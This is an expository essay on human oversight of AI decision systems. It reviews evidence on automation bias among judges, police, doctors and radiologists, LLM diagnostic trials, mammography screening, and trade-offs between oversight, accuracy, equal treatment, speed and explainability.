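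The second result is based on only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons, and results varied widely between experiments. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with small human checks. Most importantly, the update covers any task that people and AI do together, which is much broader than oversight. The 0.53 is encouraging for a hospital that already employs doctors, but an office whose software already outperforms its officials has more reason to worry about the 0.35.

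*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (November 2026) reports a counterexample, in which people working with the language model GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than either people alone (55.5%) or the model alone (71%). They improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself. The paper attributes this to people's skill in drawing out useful answers, checking them for errors and relying on them to the right degree. A user who can ask a model for its working, or rephrase the question, has more information to judge the answer by than an official who sees only a recommended refusal. The advantage over the model alone may not hold for the best models of late 2026, which are well ahead of GPT-4o.

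### Judges, police and child-welfare staff

In several American jurisdictions, judges see a defendant's risk score before deciding whether to release them until trial. According to Green, field studies show that these judges frequently detain people despite a recommendation to release them. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so introducing the scores has widened racial disparities in detention.

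It is hard to prove that any particular override was a mistake, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, and a judge may know something that the score leaves out. Bias in how judges used their discretion seems a more likely explanation for the racial gap. The judges' extra knowledge could explain the gap only if they regularly had more unfavorable information about Black defendants that the score had missed.

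Judges departed from the advice too often in one direction, while London police officers monitoring a live facial recognition system accepted too many of its matches. The officers judged matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, even though they were free to reject them.

The best-known success comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years because of neglect or abuse. Staff use the score to help decide which cases to investigate. A 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which Green cites, found that staff overrode many erroneous scores. Green also mentions that the county requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. This rule should discourage staff from overriding scores, which makes the result more notable.

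"Many" does not mean all, and a full assessment would also require knowing how often staff overrode correct scores. Green treats the case as an exception and contrasts it with research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse.

### Overseeing language models

Much of Green's evidence concerns scores and simple predictions, so it might not apply to systems that answer in fluent sentences, but the newer experiments mostly find the same two mistakes.

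In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases with ordinary reference materials, and half of them also had GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

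*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes another experiment in which people were poor at telling good answers from bad. Participants saw a model's two leading answers to each question. They rejected the model's suggestion 39% of the time when it was wrong and 23% of the time when it was correct. By the formula above, rejections at these rates reduce errors only if the AI is wrong in more than 37% of cases. The true threshold is higher, because the formula assumes that rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, and participants who rejected a wrong suggestion found the correct answer only 28.9% of the time.

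AI agents can be harder to check because they carry out a whole task before anyone looks at the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Like the mammography readers, participants had the most trouble with errors that were not obvious, and they were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others produced evidence of it but misread it.

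Evidence from ordinary work is more reassuring, though less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a language model's assessments. The notes of doctors who had the model's help were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. These doctors could question and examine their patients in person. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the analysis cannot show whether the doctors would have caught any.

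### What researchers have tried

Most guidelines mention training as a remedy. Green reads the older research as showing that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with language models, which Sánchez describes in detail. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The course therefore did not make them immune to automation bias, but it may still have helped. The trial could not test this because it had no untrained doctors for comparison.

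Practice alone may not help much either. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes its authors' experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. Green cites experiments in which this improved the results, and Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* recommends it to radiologists as the cheapest protection available. Deciding first mainly guards against accepting wrong outputs, but it may also make it harder for people to give up their own answer when the AI is right.

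An organisation can avoid that difficulty by combining the two answers itself. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on simulations with more than 2,100 written case descriptions and five AI models. Combined human and AI diagnoses were the most accurate, especially on open-ended questions. In such a simulation, no doctor has to decide whether to accept the AI's diagnosis. However, combining answers also means that no individual makes the final decision, which would be awkward for an office that must give the cleaner a reason.

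*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a warning that varies with the case. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

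This is the most promising of the remedies for individual overseers because, unlike a general warning, a signal that differs between good and bad advice can in principle reduce both mistakes. But the trial tested the two cues together, so it does not show which one helped. The traffic light also relies on other models for part of the checking. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green even though the advice is wrong.

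Reorganising the work may help more than alerting the person. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same over-reliance. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues also find better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they warn that other features of those experiments could explain this.

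Zhu (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, redesigned a whole process. An AI system carried out 280 complete research projects. Critical failures occurred in 72% of projects without constraints, and in 16% after Zhu added three points at which a person had to decide. But at the same time, Zhu moved data handling and statistical estimation from the language model to ordinary software, which could account for some or even most of the improvement.

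Several of these experiments use planted errors to measure automation bias, but none of the trials described here shows whether planting errors regularly would keep overseers alert in daily work. An office that tested its caseworkers this way would also have to recheck a sample of the recommendations they overturned, since planted errors don't reveal when caseworkers reject correct recommendations.

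All remedies that depend on the overseer's judgement face a further problem if that judgement deteriorates. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. Seasonal changes or a different mix of patients might explain some of the decline, and nobody knows whether it lasts.

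### Where oversight worked

Green concludes that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies require. More recent experiments mostly support this for the arrangement he considers, in which one person sees a prediction about one case and decides whether to follow it. He calls the scope for improvement an open empirical question. Oversight has worked in some cases, and those cases have some features in common.

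The first is an output that is easy to check. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in mammography and colonoscopy because it points to a spot the doctor can recheck in seconds. Checking a complete diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the contrast between the visible false alarms and the missed cancers in the British experiment, as well as the 2023 experiment, in which radiologists tended to follow the finished rating the AI suggested.

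The second is information that the system lacks. Allegheny's staff screen calls about particular children, so they probably knew things about a case that the score did not include. The doctors in the chatbot trial could examine their patients. Reviewers without such information have a hard task because, as Green notes, evaluating a prediction can be harder than making one. But extra information is not enough by itself. Judges also know more about a defendant than the risk score contains, and they often seem to have used their discretion badly.

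Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 analysis that people added most where they were better at the task than the AI. An office that bought its software because it outperformed the staff is usually in the opposite situation. This is another reason to reserve staff time for questions such as who lives at an address.

Some failures are invisible to any individual overseer, however capable. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone independently tested it. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so even a doctor who correctly dismissed every false alert on her ward would not have known how many cases the model was missing.

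## Where human oversight conflicts with accuracy, equal treatment and speed

An overseer can make a good system less accurate, so an organisation may be unable to provide both the oversight and the accuracy that the 2019 European guidelines ask for. The High-Level Expert Group gave one general rule for conflicts between its requirements:

1. Identify the interests and values that the system affects.
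2. Where they conflict, acknowledge the trade-off openly and weigh the risk it poses to ethical principles, including fundamental rights.
3. Give reasons for the choice, document it, and keep reviewing whether it is still right.
4. If there is no ethically acceptable trade-off, do not go ahead with the system in that form.

*Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* quotes the group's pilot checklist, which has an item headed "Documenting trade-offs". The checklist also warns that completing it is not evidence of legal compliance, so a carefully documented trade-off may still be unlawful.

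The rule doesn't rank the requirements. A rent office can follow it whether it keeps its reviewers and accepts more wrong decisions or removes the reviewers. The rule's most useful words are "in that form", which suggest changing the arrangement before abandoning the system. For example, an office could review different cases or give its reviewers other information.

Under the AI Act, a provider cannot omit human oversight from a high-risk system on the grounds that the system is accurate, although Article 14 doesn't specify how many outputs a person must examine. The German Ethics Council says that German law never determines what is lawful by weighing consequences alone, because people have certain unconditional rights to protection. A German authority therefore couldn't defend a procedure merely by showing that it led to fewer mistakes.

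### When an overseer improves accuracy

The more accurate a system is, the better its reviewer must be at telling wrong outputs from right ones. An office can calculate how much a particular reviewer raises or lowers accuracy, though none of the guidelines provide this calculation.

Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and is right with probability *p*. A reviewer overrides a share *h* of its wrong outputs and a share *f* of its right ones. A decision ends up right if the system was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the system was wrong and the reviewer overrode it:

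final accuracy = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*h*

The same reviewer can therefore be a help with one system and a hindrance with its successor. Here is one who overrides 60% of wrong outputs and 4% of right ones:

| Accuracy of the system alone | Accuracy after review | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.8% | +8.8 |
| 90% | 92.4% | +2.4 |
| 95% | 94.2% | −0.8 |
| 98% | 95.3% | −2.7 |

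The human reviewer stops being useful once the system is right in about 94% of cases. Even a perfect reviewer could raise the accuracy of a system that is right 98% of the time by only two percentage points.

In practice, the two rates would probably change with the system. A reviewer who learns that the software has improved may override it less, which lowers both *f* and *h*. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. An office therefore can't assume that one measurement of its reviewers will hold for the next version.

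The formula also counts every error equally. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 refusals and 20 of them are wrong. The reviewer in the table reverses 12 of the wrong refusals but also approves 39 people who don't qualify, so errors rise from 20 to 47. The review is still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a wrongful approval. That may well be true when a refusal can leave someone without a flat. An office that keeps its reviewers on these figures has accepted such a ratio, knowingly or not, and under the European rule it should write down why.

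An average can also hide the cases where a person would help. Suppose the software decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 wrong, so that it is right 98% of the time. Of the 1,000 claims that depend on who lives in a household it gets 150 wrong, and of the other 9,000 only 50. The same reviewer would produce these results:

| Claims reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
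| None | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| All 10,000 | 120 | 392 | 472 |
| Only the 1,000 household claims | 90 | 34 | 144 |

Reviewing every claim more than doubles the errors, but reviewing a tenth of the claims reduces errors by more than a quarter. The conflict between oversight and accuracy therefore arises partly from one form of oversight, in which a person checks every output regardless of what it concerns. To avoid the conflict, the office has to know where its software is weak, which it can't learn from the overall figure of 98%.

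### Superior medical AI and the plausibility check

The German Ethics Council wants medical AI that has proved superior to reach every patient group it could help. This can conflict with its demand that doctors check the AI's recommendations for plausibility and that developers present the results in a way that encourages such checks.

A system that outperforms doctors is most valuable when it reaches a correct answer that a doctor would not have reached. That answer may well look implausible to her, and if she rejects it, her patient loses the benefit that the council wanted every patient to have. But her review is only a formality if she never rejects an answer.

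The two demands are easier to reconcile if the doctor checks the information the system used rather than its conclusion. She can make sure that the scan belongs to this patient, that the blood sample was not contaminated and that the system's data included any recent operation. The council suggests something similar when it asks for strict diligence in collecting and passing on data. Even a correct diagnosis doesn't settle whether a frail man of 90 should have surgery, and the council also wants doctors to take full account of the patient's individual situation.

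#### Diagnosing difficult cases

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an announcement from October, is about MAI-DxO, a system that makes diagnoses step by step. An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how researchers tested it. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters in which the doctor or system chooses what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis.

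MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical cases from an emergency department, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These results are a strong reason not to let a doctor working alone routinely replace the system's diagnosis with her own. The system gets 17 of every 100 difficult cases wrong. If a doctor recognised all 17 errors and found the right diagnosis in 36% of them, the physicians' overall rate, she would add about six correct diagnoses. She would cancel that gain if she also replaced six of the system's 83 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. The estimate of six is generous, because nobody recognises every error and the cases the system gets wrong are probably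 harder than average.

The results don't show that hospitals can do without doctors. As EconoTimes notes, Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not with the specialist teams to which hospitals normally send such cases. The test also didn't establish whether patients would fare better. Simulated patients have complete files, but real patients may forget symptoms or play them down, and someone has to examine them. Comparing the system with physicians also can't show how well physicians would supervise it. The next study may not show this either, because Microsoft plans to have patients at a Boston hospital interact with MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with those that physicians reach independently.

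#### Reading mammograms

Breast screening provides better evidence on whether to keep a human reader, because researchers have tested several arrangements on real patients. In the Swedish trial, the software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the examination, so at least one still looked at every woman's images.

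*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and produced no more false alarms. The trial's main measure was the rate of cancers found between screenings, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to test whether AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result met that standard.

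The trial provides good evidence for replacing the second radiologist on low-risk images, but not the first, since it never tested that. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images.

A Spanish trial went further by letting AI declare low-risk examinations normal by itself. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, applied two procedures to the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, two radiologists used the AI's help to read only the examinations it had not declared normal. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that no human read 19,917 examinations, nearly two-thirds, in the second procedure.

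Taking people out of those readings did not reduce the number of cancers found. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, detection rose by over 15% and recalls for further tests by around 14%. The standard procedure had found 198 cancers and recalled 4.8% of the women, so the increases amount to roughly 30 more cancers and 210 more recalls. During the trial, radiologists still read the low-risk images under the standard procedure and could catch what the AI had missed. In ordinary use nobody would read those images, so a clinic that adopted the method would need another way to notice if the AI got worse.

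*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares an AI system with the first human reader on 115,973 past cases. The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the human reader 7.54, but the AI would have recalled 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%. That is about two more cancers and ten more recalls for every 1,000 women. Measuring accuracy cannot settle whether the AI is the better reader, because that depends on how much unnecessary worry and testing is acceptable in exchange for one earlier diagnosis.

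People seem most useful here after the AI has flagged a possible cancer. The British readers in the eye-tracking experiment cleared more healthy women when the tool raised false alarms, but overlooked cancers it had not marked. A radiologist who examines the AI's proposed recalls knows where to look. The Spanish procedure comes close to this arrangement, since two radiologists still read the examinations that the AI did not clear.

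Giving a radiologist an AI tool may achieve little. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, a study found no significant change in detection or recalls with an AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*. The European gains came from reorganising a procedure that already used two readers.

The German Ethics Council could accept the Spanish procedure in one respect, because doctors would still plan and oversee all treatment. But nobody would check whether the 19,917 normal results were plausible. If the reason for that check is accuracy, a trial in which detection rose without it is a good argument for dropping it. A clinic would then need another reason to check every image, such as a woman's wish to have a doctor look at hers.

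### Equal treatment

Discretion lets officials fit a decision to the applicant's situation, but it also means that two officials can decide identical cases differently. For example, two applicants for a rent supplement might each have a nephew who stays four nights a week while his mother is in hospital. One official could treat the nephew as a guest and approve the first claim, while another could count him as a member of the household and refuse the second.

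How much this matters depends on how often officials disagree. An office can measure the disagreement rate by giving the same files to several of them. Suppose they approve 70% of such borderline claims, and the result depends only on who opens the file. Two officials who read the same claim independently would then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and the decisions would look largely arbitrary to applicants.

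The German Ethics Council sees advantages in standardisation. In its view, data can support or correct social workers' intuitive judgements, which is particularly important when a child may be in danger. It doesn't want a child's protection to depend on which social worker is on duty. But it warns against coarse categories that oversimplify individual cases.

These two concerns reflect two parts of equal treatment: deciding like cases alike, and deciding different cases differently when the difference is relevant. Software is usually better than people at treating like cases alike, though a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. It is often worse at distinguishing different cases, because cases that differ in reality can look identical in the data. If the residence register lists a second adult in both the cleaner's flat and her neighbour's, but the one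 in the cleaner's flat moved out in March, the software will treat the two tenants the same and refuse both.

A fault in the software can harm everyone in a category, a danger the council raises in connection with predictive policing, whereas a prejudiced official harms the people whose files she handles. But the office can correct the software for everyone at once, while it would have to retrain or supervise officials one by one. The council also observes that data-based systems can reveal human prejudice. An office that compared its officials' past decisions with the software's might discover for the first time that the officials had been refusing one group more often.

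Overrides can reintroduce inequality even when they make decisions more accurate. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 100 citizens and 100 immigrants in otherwise similar circumstances. Reviewers rescue 60 of the citizens but only 30 of the immigrants. Both groups are better off than without the review, yet an immigrant is now more likely than a citizen to be left with a wrong refusal: 70 remain, against 40. (American judges appear to have done something similar with risk scores, with the difference that many of their overrides made defendants worse off.)

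Abolishing the review would make treatment equal again, but all 200 people would be left with wrong refusals, which is hard to defend. It would make more sense to keep the review and find out why it fails immigrants. Perhaps officials telephone only applicants who speak the language well. In that case, providing an interpreter would do more for equal treatment than removing the officials' discretion.

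Discretion does less damage to equal treatment if an exception made for one person is then applied to everyone in the same situation. If an official decides that a nephew staying with his aunt during his mother's illness is a guest, she could record the fact that persuaded her. The office could then apply the same reasoning to other claims, review past refusals, and add a question about temporary visitors to its form. Another aunt in the same situation would then get the same answer, whichever official handled her claim.

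This won't capture everything, because officials can't always describe what influenced them in terms that apply to the next case. But if an official can't name any relevant difference between an applicant she approved and one she refused, that is a reason to doubt the exception. The case for unrecorded discretion is weakest where the rule consists of a few countable facts, and strongest where the decision depends on a whole situation, such as whether a family can cope.

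Reserving review for difficult cases worked well in the calculation above, but it also makes treatment less equal. If officials examine every claim that involves a shared address, people who share flats will wait longer and answer more questions than people who live alone, though they will also get more accurate decisions. That seems acceptable as long as the wait is short. It would be much less acceptable if the extra questions mostly led to refusals, because the office would then be treating poorer tenants with more suspicion in the name of protecting them.

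### Speed

Human review takes a lot of time when an office makes many decisions. Spending ten minutes on each of 100,000 decisions a year would take about 16,700 hours, which is the work of ten or eleven people at 1,600 working hours a year. Spending thirty seconds on each would take about 830 hours, or roughly half of one person's job.

In thirty seconds an official can read the applicant's name, the recommendation and perhaps three or four figures. She might notice an annual income of 240,000 euros for a part-time cleaner and guess that someone typed an extra zero, but software can catch many such visible errors with a simple range check. She can't open the payslips, compare two addresses or telephone anyone, so she can't find errors in the record itself. The caseworker with three minutes per file mostly couldn't either.

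So the 830 hours might improve accuracy very little. In the same time, staff could do 5,000 full reviews of ten minutes each, covering one decision in twenty. The office could use these reviews for the kinds of claim its software handles badly, or for random checks of the whole system. The other 95,000 decisions would then have no human reviewer, and the office would have to say so. If staff instead spend thirty seconds on every case, the office can tell each applicant that a person reviewed her case, which is true but misleading.

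The German Ethics Council says that social media moderators often have only a few seconds to grasp the linguistic and cultural nuances that can determine whether a post is acceptable, and that they do this while looking at executions, child abuse and suicides. Algorithms can handle the volume and spare moderators some of this material, but they often fail to judge a post's cultural and social context fairly. The law can make this worse if it gives platforms more reason to fear leaving an unlawful post up than taking a lawful one down.

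Platforms need human moderators because a joke and a threat may use the same words, but a moderator with only a few seconds per post may not be able to tell them apart. Hiring more moderators would help, but no platform could give ten minutes to every post. It could reserve that time for posts that the software can't classify reliably and for removals that users contest, and leave spam to the software.

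Public offices are in a different position, because their concern about speed is often a concern about money. If an hour of an official's time costs 40 euros, a ten-minute review costs less than seven. That is a modest cost for a decision about a supplement worth 2,000 euros a year, provided that the review improves decisions. An office that says proper review is impossible should have to show this calculation, since the European rule calls for a documented weighing of interests, and the staffing budget is one of them.

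Delay can harm the people review is meant to protect. Suppose the office requires ten minutes of review for every claim but employs only five officials. Together they have 8,000 hours a year, enough to review 48,000 claims. After a year 52,000 applicants are waiting, which is 13 months of work at that rate. The cleaner may lose her flat while she waits for someone to confirm a claim that the software would have approved correctly in a second.

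If the software refuses one claim in ten, and officials review only the refusals, they need about 1,700 hours and the backlog disappears. Some refusals would still take weeks to settle, for instance when a former tenant has to confirm that he moved out. The office could pay a provisional supplement while the official makes his enquiries, so that the cleaner could pay her rent, but it would not recover all the money paid to people who turned out not to qualify.

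## Where explainability conflicts with accuracy, independent judgement, privacy and secrecy

An office can lose accuracy by choosing a simpler model so that it can explain the results. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, quotes the 2019 European guidelines as saying that "trade-offs might have to be made" between explainability and accuracy, because improving either may reduce the other. The quoted sentence does not specify how large the loss is or whether it occurs with every kind of data.

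### Whether readable models are less accurate

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, illustrates the usual view with a chart in which the most accurate models are the hardest to interpret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to a similar chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, because it was not based on any data. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, income and missed payments. She argues that with well-prepared data of this kind, simple models often do about as well as complex ones.

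Her best-known example is COMPAS, the American software for predicting rearrest, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm that searches for short lists of rules produced a rival model, which predicts an arrest within two years for only three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. The short one may do better in practice, because staff have fewer factors to type in and so fewer chances to make a mistake. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

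The comparison with COMPAS shows that secrecy did not improve accuracy, but not that complexity never does. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. For evidence about complexity, she relies on other studies of reoffending, in which standard machine learning tools did no better than interpretable ones, and on her own work predicting failures in New York's power grid. There, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained far more by reading the models, finding faults in the data and correcting them.

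Recent tests support a slightly weaker claim. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which opaque models were more accurate than interpretable ones, but by a limited margin. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network. In the paper's main comparison, it matched the black-box models on two datasets but trailed one of them on another dataset. Even a limited loss of accuracy can matter. If a bank decides 100,000 applications a year, a loss of half a percentage point means 500 more mistakes.

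*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that models designed to be as sparse as possible took significantly longer to train. Some interpretable methods also predicted quantities consistently better than others, so poor results from one interpretable model don't show that a bank needs a black box.

For structured data, much of the conflict comes from the choice of model and how much effort goes into building it. The conflict is harder to avoid with scans and free text. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she believes some forms of it need not reduce accuracy.

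She proposes two rules. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This would not reduce accuracy, but it does not cover cases where the black box is slightly more accurate. The second would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The second rule seems more useful for the difficult cases, because a regulator could see how much accuracy the bank would lose with an interpretable model and judge whether an explanation is worth that loss.

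### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The main argument for accepting opaque systems comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without a settled explanation. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials refuted the theory. On this view, a hospital should ask whether careful tests have shown that a system works, because insisting on a less accurate model that doctors can understand would leave some patients undiagnosed.

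Some authors have called the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers should take this into account. The reply has some force because an accurate system doesn't help if doctors ignore it. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, an interpretable system in 88% and a black box in 92%. If doctors adopt the interpretable system's answer in nine cases out of ten but the black box's in only half, they will be right in 87.2% of cases with the interpretable system and 86% with the black box. But if doctors adopted the black box's answers as often, it would be the better choice.

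The comparison with aspirin is weaker where a system's behaviour depends on local circumstances. Rudin describes a neural network that read X-rays partly by picking up the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine and nothing about the patient's body. Such a system could do well in one hospital and badly in another with different equipment. Another network, which predicted deaths from pneumonia, rated people with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This was accurate because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, but it would have been dangerous to use the ratings to decide who could go home.

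The pneumonia case can be used to support either side. Supporters of readable models point out that doctors could notice the odd rule for asthma and correct it. Their opponents reply that the network was right about what it was trained to predict, so hospitals should use a system only for the exact purpose for which it has been tested. Restricting use in this way works if a hospital can run that test and keep repeating it, but a readable model is safer if staff are likely to use the system for something else.

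Blackman (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a strong case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but no equally strong case against every tool that lacks an explanation. The argument from medicine also does not apply well to benefits and loans. A patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, whereas the cleaner wants the right decision and also needs a reason she can dispute if the office refuses her rent supplement.

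### Keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards

Many organisations try to avoid choosing between accuracy and explainability by keeping an accurate black-box model and approximating it with a simpler one, as LIME and SHAP do. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarises a paper by the legal scholars Babic, Cohen and colleagues, who stress that the opaque model still makes the decisions.

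Rudin objects that these explanations must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, the organisation could use it instead. An approximation can also reproduce the black box's predictions using different variables. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so Rudin argues that COMPAS may have used those instead.

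*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, by contrast, that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand a system, justify their decisions and reach more accurate ones. This is plausible for a doctor who can also examine the patient, but much less comforting for someone contesting a refusal, because the approximation may be wrong in her case.

An organisation would also struggle to find out how good its explanations are. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) deliberately damaged some explanations and checked whether they scored lower on standard quality measures. On some widely used measures, the damaged version scored higher than the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer suggest testing instead whether one can rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation. This test measures how much information the explanation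 contains, but not whether a loan officer understands it.

### Explanations that persuade

Guidelines ask for explanations partly so that overseers can tell when to disagree. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The researchers chose the examples so that the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that had most influenced the AI.

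For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88%. That difference could easily be due to chance, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, except on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could recognise the AI's mistakes there without help.

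Earlier studies had reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in almost all of them the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, people alone detected fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. If the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it.

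An explanation can therefore reduce errors overall while making the overseer less likely to catch the system's mistakes. Suppose 100 of the rent software's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Without explanations, a caseworker overturns 50 of the wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones, leaving 140 wrong decisions. With explanations, he overturns only 40 and 45, leaving 105 wrong decisions, but he misses ten more wrong recommendations. If 400 of the 1,000 were wrong and he overturned the same shares, explanations would increase the number of wrong decisions from 260 to 270.

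Much of this conflict seems to come from explanations that support only the AI's own answer. Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive design that added an explanation for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. As intended, people then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They may have become suspicious without being able to find the right answer. Replacing the AI's explanations of the reviews with ones written by a person also made no significant difference to accuracy.

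People still liked the explanations. For the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the human-written adaptive explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. An office that asked its caseworkers whether explanations helped could therefore easily get the wrong answer.

A traffic-light signal that gave no reasons seems to have helped doctors use ChatGPT's advice in a 2026 trial, which points to a different design. An overseer may benefit more from knowing when a system is likely to be wrong than from reading an explanation of its answer.

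### Seeing the model and missing the mistake

Rudin expects readable models to support independent judgement. COMPAS scores do not factor in the seriousness of the current charge, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. If judges could read the model, they would see the omission and could allow for it.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar expectation in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Only some participants could see its formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

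People who saw the formula with two features were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features. The experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the formula, including that figure, corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

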